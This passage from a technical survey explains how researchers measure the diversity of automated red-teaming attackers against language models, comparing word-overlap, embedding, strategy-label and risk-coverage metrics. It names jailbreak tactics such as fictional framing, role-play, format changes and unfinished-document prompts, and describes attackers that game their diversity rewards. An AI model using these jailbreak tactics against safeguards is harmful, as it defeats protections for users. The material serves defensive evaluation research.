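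| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The more successful attackers also repeated themselves more. Self-BLEU worked well here because the strongest attacker reused both its trick and its wording. Two other measures, based on word frequencies and n-gram entropy, ranked the model's attackers in the same order. But all four measures count words, so their agreement does not show that the questions differed in meaning.

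A second experiment by Perez and colleagues, with a smaller attacker, shows how much word overlap can miss. As they drew more of the example questions from those that had worked, the share of generated questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, barely changed, from 33.1 to 33.7, even though the attacker was asking quite different questions.

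### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method includes both kinds of measure in the attacker's reward. Self-BLEU measures how new a prompt's wording is, and average cosine similarity measures how new its meaning is. Each term worked best with a weight of 1. Since overlap and harm were both scored from 0 to 1, repeating a prompt word for word could lower the reward by as much as a fully toxic reply raised it.

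The attacker was a model with 137 million parameters. In one task it continued the first four words of a film review, aiming to make the defender's continuation toxic. In another it wrote instructions for two chatbots. Hong and colleagues ran every method with three random seeds and generated 100,000 prompts per method in the first task and 40,000 in the second. On the film reviews, the curious attacker succeeded about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied on both measures. Against the chatbots, it also succeeded more often than ordinary reinforcement learning, probably because effective prompts were harder to find there and exploring helped.

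They also tested a rival method that rewarded variety in the defender's replies. The attacker trained this way often repeated nearly the same question and got different answers, so variety in the replies is poor evidence of variety in the attacks.

Hong and colleagues evaluated their attacker with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same two kinds of measure they had trained it to improve. In one comparison, however, they rewarded only new wording, and embedding diversity rose as well. That rise is better evidence of real variety than a gain on a rewarded measure.

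Varied prompts can still exploit the same weakness. Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes sent one of the chatbots unfinished sentences, because that chatbot tended to continue a text instead of following it as an instruction. Unfinished sentences can be about anything, so an attacker could trigger this one failure with prompts that are far apart in both words and embeddings.

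The judge's errors can inflate a diversity score too. Against a chatbot with much more safety training, the curious attacker found 196 prompts that a classifier counted as successes. The paper's printed examples are innocent questions about subjects such as college football, and the chatbot politely replies that the question makes no sense. The classifier gave one such reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Unrelated false alarms will look very diverse, so a tester should read a sample of the successes before measuring their diversity.

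When Beutel and colleagues later reran the curiosity method as a baseline for their own, they changed it to compare each prompt only with those from the last ten batches. This limits the computation, but an attacker can return to an old trick after ten batches and receive the full bonus for it.

### Two attackers from 2026

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. The attacker receives a harmful request and rewrites it with one of nine techniques described in its instructions. Training penalises the attacker when a successful attack resembles those in a pool of its past successes, again measured by Self-BLEU and average cosine similarity. For a similarity of $x$, the penalty before weighting is $e^{kx} - 1$, where $k = \ln(11/6)$. The penalty is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1, so it more than doubles when the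 similarity doubles.

To see what kept the attacks varied, Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, the training of the other two models, or both. They measured the variety of 1,000 outputs from each attacker as one minus the average of the same two similarities.

| What the training included | Output diversity | ASR, weaker defender | ASR, stronger defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, and all three models trained | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
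| All three models trained, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty, only the attacker trained | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No penalty, only the attacker trained | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained alone without a penalty collapsed into fixed templates. Adding the penalty helped a little, and training the other two models helped far more. The 0.514 in the second row is the most trustworthy of the high scores, because that attacker was not rewarded for raising it. Adding the penalty raised the score from 0.514 to 0.588, but the penalty targets these same measures, so part of the gain may come from the attacker learning to satisfy them. The success rates against the stronger defender are some independent evidence that variety was useful, although the paper's text gives the lowest rate as 2.8% and its table gives it as 0.2%.

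Both similarities also depend on the requests the attacker receives. An attacker that applies one technique to 1,000 different requests will produce texts that differ in wording and meaning.

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA report less consistent results in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted an attacker that works on goals it has never seen, such as getting a chatbot to produce hidden control codes. They first collected attacks from the untrained attacker, then rewarded each new attack during training for having a low average cosine similarity to that fixed collection.

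Adding the cosine term worked in one configuration. The attacker succeeded slightly less often on the goals it had trained on and somewhat more often on unfamiliar goals, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. But when the researchers added the term to the configuration that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. They gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights, and every result comes from a single run. The experiment therefore shows that a cosine term can help or do damage, but not how often either happens.

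The collection also never changes, so the diversity term rewards an attacker for moving away from how it behaved before training but does not penalise it for repeating itself afterwards. An attacker that found one prompt far from the collection could keep sending it. Padmakumar and colleagues also used the same encoder for the reward and the evaluation. When they read the attacks, they could not identify any new features in those from attackers trained with the diversity term, even though the cosine score had improved.

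### Comparison with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, devised a test of whether a diversity measure responds to meaning. They asked crowd workers to write several responses to the same context. Some workers had to vary the content of their responses and others had to keep it similar, but all were encouraged to vary their wording. A measure passes if it scores the sets with varied content higher than those with similar content. A measure that only counts shared words has little basis for distinguishing them, because the wording varies in both.

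People were substantially better than the automatic measures at estimating how varied the content was. Hong and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that embeddings can capture differences in meaning. Both findings can be true, because an embedding can respond to meaning and still be much less reliable than a reader.

Tevet and Berant's test concerns the content of ordinary text. A red team also needs to know whether attacks vary in technique, and a measure could match human judgments of content perfectly but miss a change of technique. Testers could easily adapt their design by writing some sets of attacks that use one technique on several goals and others that use several techniques on one goal, then checking which sets a measure scores as more varied. A measure that scores the first kind higher is responding mainly to topic.

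### Faults and remedies

Replacing words with synonyms lowers word overlap, and so raises word distance, without changing the attack, as requests A and C showed. Testers can detect this by also computing embedding distance, since a large word distance with a small embedding distance suggests paraphrase. In a case described later, Tava measured a fall in embedding distance while word distance stayed flat, so a tester who measured only word distance would have missed the narrowing in meaning.

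Embeddings tend to reflect a prompt's topic more than its method of attack. Suppose an attacker uses one trick on ten goals and writes ten attacks for each. Attacks on the same goal are 0.1 apart, and attacks on different goals are 0.7 apart. Of the 4,950 pairs in the batch, 4,500 join different goals, so the mean distance is 0.65. Almost all of that distance comes from differences between the goals, which the tester supplied.

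Comparing only attacks on the same goal gives 0.1, which correctly indicates that the attacker is repeating itself. Both Tava and Padmakumar and colleagues calculate diversity this way. To catch an attacker that reuses a few tricks on every goal, testers need a measure that detects when attacks on different goals share a technique, either by labelling the technique or by separating style from goal in the embedding.

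*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that store a new prompt for training only if it is far enough from the stored ones, measured by number of edits or cosine distance. It argues that two prompts can be far apart on either measure without being different kinds of attack.

**Length.** Padding makes two texts look less alike when they are compared by word overlap. Suppose two prompts contain the same 12-word trick followed by 10 words of their own. Each has 20 three-word runs, and they share 10 of the 30 distinct runs, so their Jaccard distance is 0.67. If each adds 90 words of its own instead, they share 10 of 190 distinct runs, and the distance rises to 0.95. Length can affect embeddings too, because many encoders ignore everything after a fixed number of words, so two long prompts with the same opening may look identical. Testers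 can compare prompts of similar length, or cut them into passages and compare the closest passages. A length penalty helps during training, and Beutel and colleagues also applied theirs to the curiosity baseline to make the comparison fair.

Self-BLEU rises as a set grows, because each added text is another reference that a request can match. Request A scores 4/6 when B is its only reference, and adding C raises its score to 1. An attacker can therefore look more repetitive simply because it succeeded more often.

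The usual remedy is to compare random subsets of equal size. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) defines a version of Self-BLEU that averages over subsets of $k$ successful attacks, and estimates it from 100 such subsets. Hong and colleagues do the same with subsets of 100 attacks, for both Self-BLEU and embedding distance.

The Vendi score drifts in the opposite direction. A hundred rewordings of one trick, each with a similarity of 0.9 to all the others, score 2.2. A thousand such rewordings score 2.8, although the attacker has found nothing new. Comparing subsets of equal size fixes this too, but it hides rare failures. If one failure accounts for 1% of an attacker's successes, a random subset of 100 will miss it about 37% of the time, and when the subset does include it, one attack in a hundred hardly changes the score. Finding rare failures requires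 comparing every success with its nearest neighbour.

Diversity scores should also appear alongside success counts. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, plain reinforcement learning produced prompts with high embedding diversity, but few of them drew highly toxic replies.

**Choice of encoder.** Encoders use different scales. One may give two unrelated English sentences a similarity of 0.1 and another may give them 0.5, so diversity scores from papers that use different encoders cannot be compared directly. Thresholds are also hard to carry over from one encoder to another. Wang and colleagues point out that a threshold set too high lowers quality because it excludes strong attacks that resemble stored ones, while one set too low admits near-copies.

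A tester can calibrate an encoder on pairs of attacks whose relation is already known, for example archived attacks paired with their rewordings, and pairs of attacks that needed separate repairs. If most of the reworded pairs fall below some distance and most of the separate failures lie above it, that distance is a reasonable threshold. If the two groups overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them and the encoder is unsuitable. Dividing by the untrained attacker's score, as Tava does, removes some of the difference in scale but does not make an encoder respond to technique.

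### Rewarding and scoring with the same measure

An attacker trained to increase embedding distance under one encoder will learn to make whatever changes that encoder exaggerates. A change of tone, an odd opening phrase or an irrelevant subject may move the embedding a long way. Reinforcement learning rewards prompts that score well, whatever the reason, so the attacker produces more of them. If the tester then measures diversity with the same encoder, the score will rise whether or not the attacks have become more varied.

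The effect can change a ranking even when it is small. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, the attacker rewarded for its average distance from all earlier prompts ranked ahead on average embedding distance but behind on the word-based score.

The remedy is to keep at least one encoder out of training and use it only for scoring. It should come from a different family and have learned from different data, because encoders trained alike are likely to exaggerate the same changes. Suppose that, after calibration to the same scale, mean distance rises from 0.30 to 0.50 on the rewarded encoder but only to 0.32 on the held-out one. Most of the gain then probably comes from exploiting the rewarded encoder. If both distances rise to about 0.50, the texts have changed in some way that both encoders detect, although it may still be a change of topic.

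A held-out encoder is no longer held out once developers use it to choose between training runs. Over many runs, they will select attackers that happen to do well on it, which is a slower form of the same problem. They can reserve another encoder for the final comparison, or have people read a random sample of attacks without being told which attacker produced each one.

### Scoring attackers P and Q

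In the earlier example, attacker P rewrote fictional framing in new words, while attacker Q kept the archived wording but asked for the answer in an unusual format. Suppose also that P's four attacks are 0.90 apart in word distance and Q's are 0.40 apart, and that both batches have embedding distances of 0.10.

| Measure | Attacker P | Attacker Q |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance to the nearest archived attack | 0.95 | 0.30 |
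| Mean Jaccard distance within the batch | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Vendi score from word overlap | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Cosine distance to the nearest archived attack | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mean cosine distance within the batch | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Attacks that still work after the repair | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Every measure based on words gives the best score to P, the attacker that found no new failures. Self-BLEU would too, because P's attacks share so few runs of words. A developer who chose an update rule by these scores would keep the rule that trains an attacker to paraphrase.

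Embeddings correctly place P's attacks close to the archive and to each other, but they place Q's attacks there too. A threshold of 0.11 would separate the two attackers in this example, but the gap of 0.02 is too small to rely on because a different encoder or a few changed words could reverse it.

Using both distances together identifies P as a paraphraser, because its attacks are far from the archive in wording but close in meaning. However, combining the distances makes the mistake about Q worse. Q's attacks are close to the archive on both measures, just like near-copies, so a filter that removes near-copies before the defender's next training round would discard three attacks that still work. Those three work because of the format they ask for, and changing a request's format alters only a few of its words and hardly any of its subject. Testers can safely use such a filter to decide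 which successes to examine first, but they should replay an attack against the repaired defender before deleting it.

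## Measures of strategy: labels, clusters and style

Neither word overlap nor embeddings could reliably tell attacker Q's attacks from near-copies, although Q had switched to a new technique. To detect such a change, testers have to measure technique separately from wording and goal. They can sort attacks into a fixed list of strategies using a model, group written descriptions of each attack's tactics, or subtract the goal from each attack's embedding and compare what remains.

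### Sorting attacks into a fixed list

The tester writes a list of strategies with definitions and asks a language model which one each attack uses. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides a list of 35 tactics, such as role-play and implying the harm without stating it. The list came from reading about 200 jailbreaks that ordinary chatbot users had written.

If $p_k$ is the share of attacks with label $k$, the entropy of the labels is

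$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of strategies. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among four strategies scores 4. One that uses a single strategy for 97% of its attacks and three others for 1% each scores about 1.2, although a plain count would also give it 4.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues used this measure to test whether an attacker stays more varied when its defender trains alongside it. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model alternates between rewriting a seed request as an attack and answering that attack, and it learns from a judge's verdict in both roles. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Late in training, they sampled about 250 attacks from each attacker, using the same seed requests, and had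 GPT-4o label each attack with its dominant tactic from the list of 35.

| | Static defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy of the labels | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained against a static defender wrapped the request in a detailed narrative context in 214 of 248 attacks (86%). The self-play attacker used that tactic in 27.6% of its attacks, about as often as it played down the request or implied the harm. Its attacks were much more varied, but five tactics, a small part of the list of tactics, covered about 99% of them.

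The sample included failed attacks, and some seeds were harmless because the attacker also learns to write harmless prompts that look suspicious. The labels therefore describe the attacker's habits more than the variety of failures it found. On the harmless seeds alone, the gap was smaller, with effective numbers of about 3.3 and 4.9.

Self-play also produced more diverse attacks when diversity was measured by embedding distance, using SBERT, a family of sentence encoders. The gain over the attacker trained against a static defender is 21.8% in an earlier version of the paper and 17.80% in the current version. Much of this gain may reflect variety that the other attacker lost during training. In a separate comparison on one model, self-play raised diversity only about 4% above that of the untrained attacker.

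Liu and colleagues also conclude that self-play finds novel strategies. The labels cannot show this, because every label comes from a published list. Their other evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a given model. The untrained model's perplexity was 24.74 on the self-play attacks, against a baseline of 8.62. The paper's text attributes the baseline to attacks from the static-defender attacker, but its table attributes it to the untrained model. If the table is right, some increase is expected, because a model usually has lower perplexity on its own output than on text from a retrained copy. In either case, unusual wording can raise perplexity without any change of technique.

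### Grouping descriptions of tactics

Clustering doesn't require fixing the list in advance. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected about 16,850 jailbreaks from two public logs of chatbot conversations. For each one, GPT-4 extracted the plain harmful request, then identified the tactics added to it, including any missing from the 35. It quoted the passage that used each tactic and defined any tactic it classed as new.

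The researchers then embedded the definitions and merged those that met a similarity threshold of 0.75. They compared definitions because tactics with different names can mean the same thing. Merging reduced 105,438 extracted tactics to 5,688 clusters. Because the embeddings represent descriptions of tactics instead of the attacks, the topic of a request should have much less influence on the result.

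The number of clusters can still be a poor measure of variety. WildTeaming compares three ways of attacking the same small open model. AutoDAN evolves new prompts from jailbreaks that people wrote, PAIR has a language model revise its attack after each reply, and WildTeaming's method combines randomly chosen tactics from the collection.

| Method | Tactic clusters | Mean similarity of successful attacks | Success at finding distinct attacks |
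|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 36 | 0.969 | 19.4% |
| PAIR | 27 | 0.530 | 59.5% |
| WildTeaming | 55 | 0.527 | 88.1% |

The last column averages the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks on a goal within 30 tries. Two attacks count as distinct if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. A method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%, so AutoDAN's score means it almost never found a second. However, AutoDAN scored higher than PAIR on tactic clusters.

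Either of two effects could explain AutoDAN's count. A long template can contain many tactics, and GPT-4 may describe the same tactic differently in two near-copies, which would split it into two clusters. WildTeaming gave its attacker a varied set of tactics to combine, which partly explains its high count.

The number of clusters also depends on how many attacks a tester collects. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clusters successful attacks from two settings of one attacker. The setting with more successes produced 24 clusters of requests, and the other produced 14. The extra clusters were mostly finer divisions, and both settings covered a similar range of harms. As with Self-BLEU and the Vendi score, testers should compare equal numbers of attacks. Clustering can also miss rare techniques. The study required at least 15 successful attacks per cluster,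 so a technique with fewer could not form one.

### Removing the goal from the embedding

Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward an attacker for changing its approach but not for changing the topic. They treated an embedding as having a goal part and a style part, then removed the goal part.

They start with an example attack for each goal in a training batch and embed all the examples. A standard procedure called QR decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions that span these embeddings. If the directions form the columns of a matrix $B$, the projection onto the goals is

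$$M = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top,$$

and the style part of an attack $x$, whose embedding is the row vector $\phi(x)$, is

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x)M.$$

Suppose embeddings have four dimensions and the goals in a batch span the first two. One trick applied to two goals gives attacks at (4, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 3, 0), and a different trick applied to the first goal gives (4, 0, 0, 3). On the full embeddings, the cosine distance is 0.64 between the attacks that share a trick and 0.36 between the attacks that share a goal. Removing the first two dimensions leaves (0, 0, 3, 0) for both attacks that share a trick, so their distance falls to 0, while attacks with different tricks are 1 apart.

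During training, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. After each one, a message tells it whether the attempt succeeded and, from the second attempt on, warns it if the attempt was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big),$$

where $x_T$ is the latest attempt, $x_t$ is an earlier one and sim is cosine similarity. The maximum picks out the most similar earlier attempt, so one close repeat is enough to lower the reward. After rescaling this term, Beutel and colleagues multiply it by the scores for success and brevity. Multiplication means that an unusual attack that fails earns almost nothing, and so does a successful copy.

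They tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. They trained three copies of each attacker, and each copy made ten attempts at each of 654 unfamiliar goals. The table gives average results for jailbreaks, with diversity measured by cosine distance before and after removing the goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
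| Prompting with one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attempts | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Repeated attempts, overall difference rewarded | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, style difference rewarded | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Both attackers trained on repeated attempts produced more varied attacks than the curiosity baseline and, on average, succeeded more often. The difference in success is uncertain because the baseline's rate varied widely between copies (0.69 ± 0.42). The style reward raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 and lowered success slightly, although results varied between copies here too.

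In a second task, the attackers wrote prompt injections. The trained attackers all had overall diversity of about 0.20, but their style diversity ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The attacker with the style reward had the highest style diversity and succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 42% for the one rewarded for overall difference.

Among the trained jailbreak attackers, the best score on each style or overall measure came from the attacker rewarded on that measure, as Beutel and colleagues expected. The example attacks they print are therefore important evidence. In the prompt-injection examples, the style-rewarded attacker often made the same request in the same way and added slang or a cheerful sign-off. The style part of an embedding contains everything the goals do not account for, including tone. The curiosity baseline's prompts also looked fairly uniform to a person reading them, even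 though its diversity scores seemed high.

The projection also assumes that attackers pursue their assigned goals, but in the jailbreak task they often did not. The attackers trained on repeated attempts drew out the specific harm they were assigned only about 3% of the time, because they mostly learned to satisfy a general moderation classifier. When an attacker writes about something else, part of that topic may survive the projection and look like style.

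The projection removes more of the embedding as the batch includes more independent goals, and nothing remains when there are as many as the embedding has dimensions. Since the goal directions come from example attacks, it may also remove techniques that appear in those examples. Testers should use the same goals and examples for every attacker they compare, then check the measure on pairs of attacks whose techniques they already know.

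### What labels and clusters get wrong

If a labeller must choose from a fixed list, it has to put a new technique under the closest existing label, so the count of new strategies stays at zero. Adding an "other" class, with a short written description of each attack put there, lets testers find new techniques if they read the descriptions. They should also read a random sample from the largest classes, because a labeller may use a familiar label even when "other" is available. A rise in the "other" share from 2% to 15% could mean that the attacker has found new techniques or that it has begun writing nonsense.

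When readers add a strategy to the list, they also need to relabel the archive. Otherwise, an old technique that the labeller had given a different label will look new the next time it appears.

Published lists differ in how finely they divide strategies, from a handful of groups to thousands. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts techniques into seven families with up to three levels of detail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a list with eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and WildTeaming's clustering produced 5,688 groups. The lists also draw boundaries in different places. Giarrusso and colleagues note that their "fictional framing" matches one category in an earlier list and partly overlaps another, which covers jokes.

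Coarse labels can hide repetition. An attacker that knows only one trick from each of seven families, and keeps repeating those seven, will appear to cover every kind of attack. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, has complete coverage when measured by category, because it includes at least one mechanism from each of its eight categories, but it does not include all 17 mechanisms.

Fine labels have the opposite fault, because they can make a variation on an old strategy look new. Giarrusso and colleagues treat role-play as one technique, while an earlier list that they cite separates defined characters from imaginary AI systems and divides the latter into three types. Switching from one type of imaginary AI to another would therefore count as a new strategy under the earlier list but as a repeat under theirs.

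Testers can deal with both faults by reporting results at several levels of detail. For example, one attacker might use six families but only seven specific techniques, while another uses three families and fifteen techniques. The first is more varied by family and the second by technique, so reporting only one level would hide the disagreement. If an update rule ranks higher at every level, its advantage does not depend on how someone drew up the list. Where the levels disagree, testers can use the repair test.

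**Combined techniques.** WildTeaming found an average of more than six tactics per jailbreak in the chatbot logs. Liu and colleagues and the MLCommons benchmark both record only the dominant tactic in each attack. This makes shares easy to calculate and stops one attack from counting twice, but it can hide the tactic that makes the attack succeed. If an attacker puts a different story around the same obscured wording each time, the labels may follow the stories even though the attacks succeed because of the obscured wording.

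Giarrusso and colleagues instead designed their labels to record combinations of tactics. They collected and hand-labelled 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked a model. Recording every tactic ensures that no part of an attack is hidden, but old attacks can then easily look new, because a list of 35 tactics allows 595 pairs. A new pair deserves attention only if the attack needs both tactics, which testers can check by removing one at a time and sending the attack again.

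**Labelling errors.** Random labelling errors make a narrow attacker look more varied. If an attacker always uses the same tactic but the labeller mislabels 10% of its attacks, with the errors spread evenly over the other 34 labels, the effective number of strategies is about 2. Liu and colleagues measured 1.9 for the attacker trained against a static defender, so that attacker may have been even narrower than it appeared. Errors matter more when testers count new strategies, because a single wrong label can add one to the total.

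Testers can estimate the error by having people and more than one model label the same attacks independently. The share of labels that match is not enough, because two labellers who often choose the commonest tactic will agree frequently by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

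Two labellers would agree by chance about 75% of the time with the tactic shares that Liu and colleagues found for the static-defender attacker, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.20. With the self-play attacker's shares, chance agreement is about 24%, so the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.74. Testers should therefore calculate kappa separately for each attacker.

Even a vote among several models may be unreliable. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six language models vote on which of 14 kinds of cyberattack each request concerned. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two labellers, was only 0.053 overall, though agreement was higher for narrow categories than for broad ones. A majority vote can therefore produce a complete set of labels even when the models barely agree. These categories describe goals, so the result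 does not measure how well models label techniques.

### Systems that claim to invent strategies

Several recent systems add strategies to their own lists as they attack. *ATTCK-R* (2026) shows how easily such a list can grow without a clear new technique. It reports the tactics that remained after runs with three attackers and eight targets. Two of the eight most common, "progressive context anchoring" and "incremental context framing", were absent from the starting list, and the paper presents them as evidence that the system can find new tactics or vulnerabilities. Both names suggest a gradual build-up of context, and "request framing" was already on the starting list. The names alone are not enough to tell whether these are one tactic or two. Comparing the definitions, as WildTeaming's researchers did, would be a better test.

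*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects new attack procedures by performance. Its system starts with a library of 16 written procedures and tries them on a set of harmful requests. It then examines the requests that none of them solved and writes new procedures by refining an old one, combining several, or devising one for a pattern of failure that the library does not cover. It keeps any new procedure that solves at least one of the remaining requests. Success rates rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 13.4 on another.

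This condition tests whether a procedure is useful, but meeting it is weak evidence that the procedure is new. The first stage tries each procedure at most once per request, so an old one might succeed on a second try. If an old procedure had a 5% chance of succeeding on each of 40 unsolved requests, an exact copy of it would solve at least one of them 87% of the time and join the library as new. A fair control would give the old procedures the same number of extra tries. One procedure that Wen and colleagues cite as novel presents the request as an unfinished document, but their starting library already included code completion and filling in tables.

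*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the cause of a failure. Its system attacks AI agents that edit files and run commands. Before each attack, the system records why the attack should work, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would refute the explanation. It adds an explanation to its list of findings only if at least three tests have confirmed it and (confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) is at least 0.6. An explanation confirmed in three of five conclusive tests scores 0.57, so it is not added.

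The system found 117 such explanations, which Mao and colleagues group into eight families. On unfamiliar tasks, attacks based on them succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. When the researchers removed the conditions named in the explanations, the success rate on one benchmark fell by 41.11 points. This supports the explanations as a group, but the researchers removed the conditions together, so it does not show that the 117 explanations describe 117 separate failures. Removing one condition at a time and replaying the other attacks would show which explanations overlap.

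### Scoring P and Q by strategy

To apply these measures to attackers P and Q, suppose the four archived attacks are short stories. P's four attacks are a diary, a letter, a play and a film script. Q also uses short stories but requests the answer as a table in two attacks and as code in the other two.

| Measure against the archive | Attacker P | Attacker Q |
|---|---|---|
| New strategies, broad list, all techniques recorded | 0 | 1 |
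| New strategies, broad list, dominant technique only | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| New strategies, broad list without format transformation | 0 | 0 |
| New strategies, fine list of literary forms and formats | 4 | 2 |
| Style distance to the nearest archived attack | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Attacks that still work after the repair | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Q's change shows up under a broad list only if the list includes format transformation or an "other" class. Even then, a labeller that records only the dominant technique may label the text as fictional framing, because most of it is still a story. P ranks above Q under the fine list because each literary form counts as a discovery.

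The style distances are calculated on the assumption that each attack has the same goal as its nearest archived attack and that the goal accounts for 80% of the squared length of each embedding. Removing the shared goal then multiplies every distance by five, raising P's from 0.10 to 0.50 and Q's from 0.12 to 0.60. This widens the gap but leaves the ratio unchanged, and P now also looks far from the archive. Removing the goal helps most when attacks on different goals share a technique, which is not the problem here.

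The broad list with all techniques recorded ranks P and Q correctly, but it gives the new label to Q's one recycled attack, so it cannot replace the repair test.

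## Coverage of risk categories

Coverage is the share of categories in a risk taxonomy where the attacker has at least one confirmed success. It measures the range of harms an attacker can elicit, which strategy labels do not show. An attacker that uses only one trick can still have high coverage if that trick works on every kind of harm.

### Beyond a simple share

Let a taxonomy have $K$ categories, and let $n_k$ be the attacker's number of successes in category $k$. Coverage with a minimum of $m$ successes is

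$$C_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,n_k \ge m\,].$$

Ordinary coverage sets $m = 1$, so a category with one success counts as much as a category with a thousand. The effective number, introduced earlier for strategies, also depends on how evenly the successes are spread. For categories it is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, of the categories' shares of successes.

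Suppose two attackers each have 100 successes in a taxonomy of ten categories. The first has 91 in a single category and one in each of the other nine. The second has 20 in each of five categories.

| Measure | 91 in one category, 1 in each of nine | 20 in each of five |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage with at least 5 successes | 10% | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Effective number of categories | 1.65 | 5 |

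Ordinary coverage gives a higher score to the attacker that concentrates on one category, but the other measures reverse the ranking. The nine single successes may also be judging errors. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker whose 100 attempts in a category all fail still has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one success there. A person should therefore check the successes in any category that has only a few.

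Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, set a much higher minimum. They give the attacker 10,000 attempts for each pair of a safety policy and a language, and count the pair as covered only if more than 1,000 distinct prompts succeed. A prompt is distinct if its overlap in two-word sequences with every earlier success is below one third. This threshold rules out isolated errors, but a pair with 900 distinct successes counts as uncovered, just like a pair with none, and one trick can still count many times if it is reworded enough. Hu and colleagues note that an attacker can raise coverage by relying on a few highly effective strategies.

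The effective number doesn't reflect how many successes an attacker has, and it can fall when the attacker finds more. An attacker with one success in each of five categories scores 5, the same as an attacker with 20 in each. If the second attacker finds 100 more successes in one of those categories, its score falls to 3.4, even though it keeps all its earlier successes. Testers should therefore also report the number of successes in each category.

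Coverage also grows with the number of successes. Wei and colleagues compared their automated search with four other methods under equal query budgets. The effective numbers below are calculated from their counts for each category.

| Method | Vulnerabilities | Categories reached | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 | 3.8 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 | 4.6 |
| Jailbreak templates | 18 | 6 of 6 | 5.4 |
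| AdvPrompter, an automated attacker | 23 | 6 of 6 | 5.6 |
| Wei and colleagues' search | 47 | 6 of 6 | 5.8 |

A random sample of 12 of the automated search's 47 vulnerabilities would cover 5.4 categories on average, barely more than the five that the human experts covered with their 12. The automated search found more vulnerabilities in every category, but these figures are little evidence that its finds were spread more widely across categories. Comparing equal numbers of successes removes the effect of sample size. A later section covers ways to estimate how many categories remain unseen.

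### Grids of risk and style

Counting risk categories alone doesn't distinguish an attacker that elicits a harm in one way from an attacker that elicits it in ten. A grid of risk categories and attack styles, or strategies, records both. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) introduced an influential version with ten risk categories and ten styles, such as role-play and deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

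The method fills the grid by rewriting stored prompts, without training an attacker. At each step, it picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk and then its style. The defender answers, and a judge compares this answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% succeeded against two less robust models.

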